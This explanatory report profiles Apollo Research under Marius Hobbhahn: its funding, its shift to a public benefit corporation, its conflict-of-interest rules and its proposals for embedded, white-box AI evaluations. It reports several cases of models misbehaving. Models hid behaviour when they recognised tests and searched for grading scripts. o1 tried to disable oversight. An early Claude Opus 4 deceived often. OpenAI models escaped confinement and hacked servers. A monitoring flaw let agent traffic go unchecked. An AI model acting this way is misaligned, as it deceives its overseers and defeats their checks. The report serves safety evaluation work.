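# Marius Hobbhahn's leadership of Apollo Research: growth, partnerships and policy engagement

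## Who is Marius Hobbhahn, and how has Apollo Research grown?

Marius Hobbhahn is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, in May 2023 and has been its chief executive since then. Apollo tests the most advanced AI models for signs that they deceive their developers and users. It also advises governments, and since January 2026 it has been a company with investors and a product to sell. Hobbhahn grew up in Nuremberg. He told the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that he studied at Tübingen, where he took bachelor's degrees in computer science and cognitive science, a master's in machine learning and a doctorate (2020–2023) in Bayesian machine learning, which uses probability to represent a model's uncertainty. He also did forecasting work at Epoch, a research group that follows trends in AI. When a writer for Prospect met him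 in late 2023, he was 27 and Apollo worked out of a shared office in Whitechapel. He explained that the name came mainly from the Greek god, for truth and light, and not from the Moon missions.

### What Apollo looks for

Apollo's work centres on scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A bookkeeper does the same by taking a little cash from the till every week and keeping the ledger tidy enough that the shop's owner suspects nothing. The owner could put a marked banknote in the till and check whether it reaches the ledger. This is an evaluation, a structured test, which Apollo uses to find out what an AI model can do or tends to do. But a bookkeeper who recognises the marked note will hand it in, which makes the test worthless. The owner could also bring in an outside auditor, though the shop would then be paying its own auditor. The AI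 equivalent is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its safety claims.

The definition has varied a little over time and between speakers. At its launch, Apollo Research described "strategic AI deception" as a model seeming aligned (seeming to want what its makers want) when it is not. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) describes models that "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals". A day after he published that, Apollo adopted a narrower definition for testing in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which covers only whether a model ever tries to subvert the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. This definition is easier to work with because evaluators can see that a model tampered with its own oversight without establishing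 what it "knows".

### Growth on grants, 2023 to 2025

Apollo Research named eight starting members in its launch post, but noted that one of them, Beren Millidge, had left on good terms and that another, Jérémy Scheurer, would join in a few months. Rethink Priorities, an established research non-profit, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations for Apollo and giving it a legal home. Apollo expected to leave this arrangement after six to twelve months. It estimated its first-year funding gap at $1.4 million and thought it could use another $7–10 million on top of what it had. It had increased that second estimate from $4–6 million within a week of launching.

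Much of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, slightly more than the stated gap, though it is unclear whether Apollo had already counted on this money when it calculated the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support* lists a second, later grant of $2,178,700. Some people worried that Apollo was growing too fast. On the *Apollo Research* page of Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to fund, Apollo replied that growing too slowly was the bigger risk, because it had more experiments in mind than people to run them and many of the team had worked together before.

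In its first annual review, Apollo Research (2024) reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, with funding from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. It also said that fundraising had taken far more of its leaders' time than they had expected, and that some candidates had gone to industry because Apollo could not match the salaries or promise a job quickly enough. Seven months later, in Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), Hobbhahn and three colleagues reported five more hires and enough money for about nine months. They were still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums year after year, and they said fundraising was the one earlier problem they had failed to fix.

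Apollo publishes no running headcount. The best public evidence is its team page from mid-2026, which listed 36 staff: Hobbhahn, 27 technical staff, four people in governance, and four in operations and finance. Of the eight starting members, only Hobbhahn, Scheurer and Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, were still there. Apollo had also dropped its work on interpretability, the attempt to read what a neural network is doing from its internal workings. Interpretability made up half of the research agenda at launch, and as late as December 2024 Apollo hoped to become the leading interpretability group outside the AI companies, but the mid-2026 team page showed no interpretability group.

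Apollo has also expanded beyond London. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, it announced a San Francisco office with three people, which it aims to grow to ten or more by the end of the year. It also announced plans for an office in Washington, DC, from June.

### The move to a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Apollo had kept this option open since its launch post, which said the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money it could find and on whether there was a product that both earned money and improved safety. Apollo was "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives" and thought that, ideally, donors and public bodies would pay for everything.

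Apollo Research (2026) announced the change on 20 January 2026. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also said that safety research lagged so far behind the models that catching up required a much larger organisation. Apollo expected safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it. It did not mention a shortage of donations, but after two years of complaints about fundraising, that probably played some part.

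A charity cannot give its assets to a private company, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer. The new company bought it from the non-profit at that value, but Apollo did not publish the price. To build its product side, the company raised a seed round, its first substantial sale of shares to investors, led by the venture firm 50Y. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. None of the investors is a frontier AI developer. Apollo described the round as oversubscribed but did not disclose how much it raised or what share of the company the investors now own.

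Philanthropy still funds part of the governance work and some of the research. The old non-profit plans to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example on building up the field of evaluations. Apollo had not settled the details when it made the announcement.

The safeguard Apollo emphasises most is reserving "mission seats" on its board of directors. The board had three seats in January, and the third is a mission seat. If the board grows to six, the sixth will be one too. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been one of Apollo's three official advisers since April 2024. He is a credible choice and has readily criticised AI companies. But the mission seats' share of the votes matters more than who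 holds them, and that share is a third whether the board has three seats or six. The mandate protects a director who votes against a profitable plan, but does not by itself stop the plan. Apollo did not say in its announcement who appoints and removes mission directors, or whether they can block anything on their own, though it did say it was working on further mechanisms.

### Hobbhahn's case for selling safety

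Alongside the announcement, Hobbhahn published an essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), marked as a personal view. He argues that some tools both make advanced AI meaningfully safer and turn a profit, and that people who care about the risks should build companies around them. By AGI he means systems that can do AI safety research on their own, on projects that would take a human expert six months or longer.

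Hobbhahn's case for selling safety products depends on customers being willing to pay for the same things that reduce extreme risks, in which case the market gives quick and plentiful feedback. Otherwise, he calls safety products "an actively bad idea", because the money pulls the organisation away from what matters. He thinks the two overlap in a few areas, such as tools for running evaluations, monitoring of AI agents, and computer security. His argument assumes that future systems will resemble today's at a larger scale, so that what a company learns now still applies. It also assumes that everyday problems are similar enough to extreme ones that a good monitor that catches an agent leaking a client's data can be adapted to catch an agent that schemes. Hobbhahn says that anyone who rejects the first assumption should reject the conclusion.

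Hobbhahn also argues that if AI takes over more of the economy, the people overseeing it will need safety tools. He points out that IT security already makes up some 5–10% of the IT market. Because the most influential players in almost any field are companies or governments, seldom non-profits, he would rather the big safety companies belonged to people who take catastrophe seriously. He thinks ordinary businesses would enter the field late and react to harms after the fact, when the worst harms have to be prevented. Safety research can also increasingly be automated and make use of more computing power. He expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on this in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would supply such sums faster than donors.

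Hobbhahn acknowledges problems with his own idea. He says theoretical work and most governance work do not suit a company. He also warns that a firm can get "pulled sideways" if it starts by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, then finds that they pay better for tests of raw capability or for training environments. He personally worries about motivated reasoning, since for nearly every trade of safety against profit there is some story in which the profit helps safety later, and he concedes that telling the good stories from the bad ones is really hard. He considers the case for monitoring the clearest, but concedes that it had not yet been verified in practice. The essay does not give an observable sign that would show Apollo's bet had failed.

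In a comment on *The case for AGI safety products* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that a safety monitor may in practice just make AI reliable enough to sell, which makes building stronger models more profitable. Apollo's side agreed that good monitors would make commercial AI more useful, but argued that a small company's monitors would add little to the work of the hundreds of people advancing frontier AI full time. That seems right about one company's effect on model capabilities, but it does not fully answer the reader's point about profits.

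### Science first, and a product called Watcher

In its May update, within four months of the conversion, Apollo moved what it calls the science of scheming ahead of evaluations. This is the study of whether and how scheming arises as models get larger and train on longer tasks. Apollo wrote that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", though they remain a source of hypotheses. Its top two questions are now whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against such preferences will fail.

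Apollo Research's product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents, blocks or corrects harmful actions as they happen, and lets a company's security team analyse past ones. In late 2026, Apollo Research said on its home page that Watcher handled trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month for companies that build agents and for multinationals. In a hiring post that year, it reported "a lot of traction" and advertised for an engineering manager and several product engineers.

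Hobbhahn has himself warned about a similar shift. In one of his examples of losing focus, a firm finds the AI developers too small a market and turns to large enterprises, without a clear argument that the work still helps with more advanced systems. Apollo does have an argument: Watcher looks for deception and attempts to escape oversight as well as leaked passwords. Only Apollo's sales figures could show whether paying customers care about the first two.

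### Can it be strict with its clients?

An obvious objection is that an evaluator with investors and a product may go easy on the companies it assesses or hopes to sell to. Part of this problem predates the PBC. In its December 2024 update, Apollo listed governments and frontier AI companies as sources of commercial income, and in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) it said that it generally asks those it works for to pay a fair market price. Developers therefore pay for at least some of their own evaluations, though the amounts are not public. Developers' money has also reached Apollo indirectly through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support together with several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo as one of eleven recipients sharing more than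 $5 million. Apollo's grant is for building monitors for scheming.

Apollo published its conflict-of-interest rules in November 2025, two months before the conversion. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its findings. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in an organisation may not take part in evaluating it.

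These rules prevent the most blatant conflict of interest, a developer paying for a favorable evaluation, and they keep an employee who holds OpenAI shares from working on OpenAI's models. But they fit a research group better than a software company. The second rule covers grants and investments but not a large order for Watcher, and a pooled fund like the one above is a borderline case. Individual employees can recuse themselves, but everyone who owns part of Apollo gains if a developer becomes a big customer, and a company cannot recuse itself from its own work. The published rules also do not mention what Apollo's investors hold in AI companies. The mission seats do not obviously fill these gaps, because a board decides on strategy and would not normally review the wording of a particular evaluation.

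*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators who work inside a developer should have no "other significant commercial business" with it. Apollo's published rules contain no such ban. Apollo may still meet the standard if no frontier developer buys Watcher, but readers can't check this because Apollo has not published a list of customers.

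The sharpest named critic, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, targets the Forum and its twelve member organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he objects that many of these groups depend on money from the effective altruism movement and exchange staff with the industry. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he looks for loopholes in the Forum's independence standard, including pending job offers, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of being invited back. The last seems the most serious for Apollo. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see its models has a reason to stay on good terms even if it doesn't charge the developer, so Apollo would have had the same reason as a pure charity.

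The PBC does add one opposite conflict of interest, which could tempt Apollo to find too many faults. Apollo sells a monitor for coding agents, and it has also probed the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own coding agents. Apollo says it is moving away from this kind of testing towards broader assessments from inside the developers, for reasons unrelated to competition.

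The best recent evidence of how Apollo behaves is its pilot with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff are working inside the company for four months. EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that Apollo had publicly said the terms fell short of its own standards, and that Alexander Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Under the publication terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An organisation bent on pleasing its client would be unlikely to criticise it in public, especially when the client's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki both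 praise Apollo on its home page. Still, an evaluator risks less by complaining about access than by publishing a damning result, and Apollo has yet to release its two reports from the pilot.

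## What access does Hobbhahn say outside evaluators need, and why?

Apollo's complaint about the OpenAI pilot rests on a view it has been developing since 2023, that outside evaluators should see roughly what a developer's own senior safety staff see. That includes the model's private reasoning and internal states, records of its training, and logs of what it does inside the company. Until recently, evaluators often got only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo published most of this argument as an organisation, but Hobbhahn has made parts of it under his own name in a talk in November 2025, in testimony to the US Senate and in a post he co-signed in November 2026.

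### Audits, and a science to support them

In November 2023, Apollo Research published *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, a framework for how auditing reduces the risk from misaligned AI. An audit makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result, and the framework assumed that regulations would require both independent external audits and action on worrying findings. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong post, thanks Apollo for writing down its assumptions but argues that such regulations do not exist and that evaluations draw effort away from passing them.

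The first half of that criticism is now dated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for independent external evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is harder to settle whether evaluations crowd out lawmaking, since their results can also give legislators a reason to act.

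Regulators also need results they can trust. In January 2024, Apollo called for a "science of evals", rigorous methods that would give people more confidence in evaluations and their results. Without agreed methods, two evaluators who disagree about the same model have no way to settle who is right.

By then Apollo also doubted that outside evaluators had enough access to the models. An evaluator with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the signals passing through the network as it works on an answer). Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which summarises a joint paper with researchers from MIT, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, argues that behaviour alone gives an incomplete picture of a model and little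 indication of how to fix it. An evaluator who understands how the model works internally can check that it does the right thing for the right reason.

### Three reasons not to wait for the finished model

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final checkpoint, the version about to be released, is not enough.

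Some of the worst risks may arise in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model within the company, often long before releasing it to the public. A misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Former OpenAI board member Toner (2026) recounted in Fortune that two OpenAI models escaped confinement during internal testing in July 2026 and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a major platform for hosting AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

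Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, another third-party evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so monitors were much less likely to check it. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this flaw, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

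Apollo's remaining reason is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn himself has argued this reason more fully than the others.

### When the model recognises the test

Hobbhahn (2025) said in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, became an issue only that year. Apollo first saw it arise spontaneously in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose outputs mentioned in "maybe 1 or 2%" of cases that it might be in a test. In a different, experimental model, the rate of such statements rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one, after a long run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The late checkpoint also regularly searched the files around it for the script that would grade it.

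Hobbhahn doubts that models' awareness of being evaluated is one developer's mistake. In a short training run with OpenAI, the researchers removed, at an early stage, the examples that mentioned evaluations, but the awareness still rose again. He expects it by default in any modern model trained with reinforcement learning.

To test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), deleting the thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that o3's suspicion affected its behaviour, but the effect was partial, and Hobbhahn says he does not fully know why. One of his guesses is that some hidden awareness remains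 after the visible thought is deleted.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model schemes, and that a test catches 80% of schemers and never flags an honest model. Of 1,000 such models, 100 scheme. The test misses 20 of them, and all 900 honest models pass, so a pass lowers the chance of scheming from 10% to 20 in 920, or about 2.2%. Suppose instead that a scheming model recognises the test 90% of the time and then always passes. Only 10 of the 100 schemers fail to recognise the test, and it catches 8 of those. The other 92 pass, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass, which lowers the chance only to 92 in 992, or about 9.3%. If the schemers that recognise one test also recognise a second test of the same kind, passing both lowers the chance only to about 9.1%.

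The example assumes a worse case than Hobbhahn reported. If schemers recognised the test 20.6% of the time, a pass would still lower the chance that a model is a schemer to about 3.9%, and o3 did not behave perfectly even when it suspected a test. But his figures count only the suspicions a model states. He asked how far anyone can trust the remaining 80% of cases, and he worried that every fix might hide models' awareness of being tested without reducing it.

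More realistic tests take longer to build, and they sometimes have to match a model's false beliefs. Apollo once built a test around the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, but the model treated GPT-5 as the only possible successor, so Apollo had to change the whole setup.

### What white-box access would add

In May 2026, Apollo Research described the access it wanted in a post written with AVERI, a research institute for AI verification and evaluation. The post draws on Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview. The model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 0.8% of cases, while probes of its internals found unstated suspicion in 6.5%. An outside evaluator who could read only the output would have missed most of these cases.

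Apollo and AVERI want evaluators to receive at least the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safety restrictions, all relevant tools, and the model's activations. They also want evaluators to be able to turn down the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, as some developers can, so that the model mistakes a test for real use. In the invented example, cutting how often the model recognizes a test from 90% to 30% would lower the chance that a model that passes is scheming from 9.3% to about 4.7%.

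The list rests on a principle of parity. If a developer's own evaluators used some form of access, outside evaluators should get its equivalent, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or can do equally good work another way. This rule seems sensible because it ties outsiders' access to what the company already does internally. Its weakness is that a developer that does little testing itself would not have to give outsiders much access.

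Activations are also useful only to people who can interpret them. When Apollo argued for this access in 2024, it planned to do a lot of interpretability work itself, but it has since dropped its interpretability team. It can still test a model that the developer has made less suspicious, but other groups may have to do some of the deeper interpretability work.

### Looking at the training run

White-box access to a finished model does not show evaluators how training shaped it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also review the training. It starts from the premise that a scheming model can evade its evaluators only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

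During training, a model may not yet meet either condition. It might at first reason openly about gaming its training, then later do so without writing it down, or learn to hide it when the developer trains against such remarks. Evaluators would then see signs of scheming in an intermediate checkpoint but not in the final one. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but thinks it likely, and argues that testing intermediate checkpoints would be worthwhile even if it were merely plausible. Such testing does not help if scheming is undetectable throughout training.

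Apollo divides training-run assessments into three levels:

- In checkpoint evaluations, the outsiders test intermediate versions, or send their tests for the developer to run. Apollo says developers should pilot the latter right away.
- In data inspections, they examine what the developer trained the model on and what it rewarded. A test can show that a model fakes good behaviour in the test. Only the data can show whether training repeatedly rewarded it for doing so.
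- In process reviews, they read a log of what the developer noticed going wrong and how it responded.

The case for process reviews is the least obvious. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning from a model and adds training examples with nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable, but after many rounds it is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts, even though nobody intended that. Apollo admits it does not know how much of this training is too much.

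Developers already do some of this work themselves, but Apollo wants outsiders involved because applied alignment teams are rushed, have little commercial reason to look for problems that customers will not notice, and cannot show the public their evidence. Apollo doubts that outsiders would be better than a developer's own engineers at finding broken training data, so it does not argue for access on the grounds that this could save developers money.

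### Embedded evaluators and the four claims

An embedded evaluation places outsiders inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee, which would let them check the model, its training and the company's procedures together. The chief executives of several developers endorsed the idea in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which the developer states its safety claims, the evaluators try to verify or falsify them, and the public can read the results. This gives evaluators specific claims to disprove, whereas with an open-ended brief, a developer could present a finding of "no major problems" as proof of safety.

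Apollo warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It calls its principles a minimal starting point that borrows from independent auditing in other industries. Other groups have described similar conditions in more detail.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees doing comparable work, as well as candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Charnock and colleagues would also make developers give a reason each time they refuse access. Resources matter just as much as access. METR and the research group Redwood spent six days inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, could not query the model they were investigating, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

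To keep evaluators independent, the Forum asks that they retain full editorial control and that funding arrangements protect them if they write an unflattering report. To give evaluators' findings some influence, Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a senior employee responsible for responding to the findings, take serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and publish which recommendations it will adopt.

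For scheming, Apollo Research wants every developer to be able to make four claims with confidence before it continues building frontier models:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
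4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Traditional testing mainly helps check the claim about evaluations. Checking the claim about training requires the training records, and checking the claim about internal deployment requires the company's logs. The claims about evaluations and deployment also depend on the claim about detection, because finding no misbehaviour means little if nobody could have detected it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) extends the approach to the monitors that watch a developer's internal agents.

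The claim about training may be the hardest to make honestly. The reinforcement learning used on production models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever a model predicts its grader will reward, according to a July 2026 paper that Apollo Research lists among its findings. Reward-seeking is not yet subversion, but a developer would have to explain why it does not lead to subversion.

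### Secrets, costs and dependence

Developers' most obvious worry is that their secrets will be stolen. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as a clever algorithm. Developers can protect bulk data by keeping the work on their own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. For short secrets, Apollo proposes little beyond non-disclosure agreements. It suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints, and notes that financial auditors and chip factories already handle secrets for competing clients.

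Charnock and colleagues think working on site can be safer than remote access because nobody has to send credentials over the internet, though visitors may overhear conversations. They suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competing developer. This may not cover an evaluator who moves on to assess that competitor, and Apollo wants evaluators to build expertise across several developers.

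Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy too, for their test sets. This is a problem for Apollo's plan to send tests to developers. Apollo discusses the danger of running an outsider's code, but not the danger that its tests end up in a model's training data.

Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. In a training-run assessment, Apollo might report only a conclusion and keep the evidence private, so readers would have to trust Apollo instead of the developer. Charnock and colleagues favour redaction rules like those of Apollo's OpenAI pilot, and want evaluators to say when a redaction affects the conclusions. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These would reassure developers but defeat most of the purpose of public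 reports.

The burden on developers seems the weakest objection. Tests of a final checkpoint can delay a release, but Apollo expects assessments of training runs to happen during training. Developers would still have to spend staff time on them. Qualified evaluators are probably scarcer than staff time, and Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

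Evaluators' dependence on developers is a more serious problem, and deeper access makes it worse, because an embedded evaluator has more to lose if the developer ends the arrangement. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes people at evaluation organisations who feared losing access to models if they spoke out. A commenter who rejected the post's guilt by association still called this "a much better criticism". Written terms can do little about this dependence, as Bak-Coleman argues of the Forum's independence standard.

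Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules deal with money and do not guarantee that a developer will invite it back. Access rights agreed in advance would help during an assessment, but the developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. A legal duty to admit evaluators would help more if the developer could not choose them. Apollo's 2023 framework assumed that regulators would demand audits. However, Apollo does not expect regulation to make training-run assessments mandatory in time, and has planned a route that does not rely on it.

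There is also no agreed way to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets operating conditions for evaluators, but an evaluator could meet them all and still use a test that misses models that scheme. Experts disagree about the tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports criticism from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and replies from researchers who defend the rigour of their own work.

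Apollo concedes that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild, so it is unclear how to test for one correctly even with perfect access. No evaluator can therefore give a catch rate for real schemers, like the 80% in the invented example. Developers could train some models to scheme on purpose and count how many an evaluator finds, but an evaluator who catches those might still miss a schemer that arose on its own.

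## What access have AI developers given Apollo?

Until late 2026, AI developers mostly gave Apollo new models to test in the weeks before release. OpenAI shared more through joint research, and in November 2026 it agreed to let an Apollo team work inside the company and examine how it trains and monitors its models. Less than three weeks later, Apollo publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the job to a small part of what it had announced.

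### Testing models before release

In 2024, OpenAI asked Apollo and METR for an extra check on GPT-4o's risks after releasing the model's text version. Apollo tested OpenAI's next major model, o1, before its full release that December. In one test, Apollo gave o1 a goal and pushed it hard to pursue that goal, and in about 5% of cases the model tried to switch off a mechanism meant to oversee it. Apollo says its 2024 work showed that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings. The test provides little evidence of how often o1 would scheme for ordinary users, who would not push it that way.

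Apollo was much blunter in May 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Anthropic blamed most of the behaviour on a flaw that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and released a later version after working on that flaw. This is close to the best that pre-release testing can do, since an outsider found a serious problem while there was still time to fix it and the developer told the public. But Apollo could only advise, and Anthropic decided when the model was good enough to release.

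Evaluation awareness has since made short tests less useful. Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before releasing the model. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model remarked so often on possibly being in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, which there was no time to run before the release.

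OpenAI has given outside testers somewhat earlier versions of its models. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, and it listed Apollo among the assessors it works with. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, that outside teams use their own methods, and that outside tests of GPT-5 had covered scheming and attempts to subvert oversight. These early checkpoints are probably versions from the run-up to launch, so access to them helps but offers much less than the training-run assessments Apollo wants.

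Developers have given substantial access to another evaluator, METR. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a lot of non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety guardrails. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR received all of this access before anyone pledged employee-like access.

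### Research with OpenAI

Before the pilot, Apollo got its deepest access by doing research with OpenAI. In their 2025 study, the two organisations trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, then ran the models through 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the models often recognised the tests, and some of the improvement may have come from behaving better when they thought they were being observed. As the previous section described, deleting o3's thoughts about being tested roughly doubled its covert actions. An effect of that size could not explain a thirtyfold drop, though awareness of being tested may matter more in the trained models than in o3 as released.

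Later joint projects examined how scheming risks change during post-training, when a developer trains a text-predicting model to follow instructions and complete tasks. According to Apollo Research, one project showed that as reward-seeking grows during training, models can increasingly put the grader's preferences above even those that OpenAI's leaders have stated. Testing only the finished model could have revealed this preference but not how it grew during training.

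Joint research differs from an audit because the developer and the outsider choose the question together, and both want an interesting answer. An auditor must be able to ask questions the developer would rather avoid, and the joint studies gave Apollo no right to do that.

### The September pledges

The push for something closer to an audit came after two OpenAI models escaped in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay "We must pace the frontier" that the leading companies should control the speed of AI development. Apollo Research describes embedded evaluators as the first step in the companies' plans. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

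Neither phrase has a fixed meaning. Charnock and colleagues understood the commitments to cover a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation, while Apollo Research took them to cover training, evaluation and deployment. Employee-like access would presumably let someone do roughly what an ordinary employee can, such as search the company's documents and ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last week.

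OpenAI soon added conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. In computer security, such a delay protects users while the company fixes the flaw. A delay is less clearly a good idea for scheming, because the quickest fix may be to train away only the visible signs. Whether it is a good idea depends largely on whether the evaluator can also examine the fix.

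OpenAI says its November programme fulfils commitments it made under the White House Accord, which are separate from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI mentioned the Accord and not Altman's promise. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the stronger of the two commitments.

Between the pledge and the pilot, OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, was a founding member of Apollo. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They defended close collaboration with outside safety organisations as a safety mechanism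 in itself. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The reasons for the firings remain contested, but they matter for the pilot because it relies on OpenAI's employees talking frankly to outsiders.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo is to send six people for four months to test the four claims about subversion that it wants every developer to be able to make.

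For the first of the assessment's two stages, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones, and relevant training data and evaluation results. It also promised records of how it had intervened in training, access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, conversations with researchers, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. No developer is known to have offered Apollo this much before. The records of interventions are especially valuable because they would make a process review possible.

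The list also has a gap, because flagged behaviour includes only what OpenAI's monitors caught. To find out what they missed, Apollo would have to search unflagged activity or stage its own attempts at subversion and see whether the monitors flag them. The promised computing power may allow staged attempts, but these would not show what models actually did inside the company.

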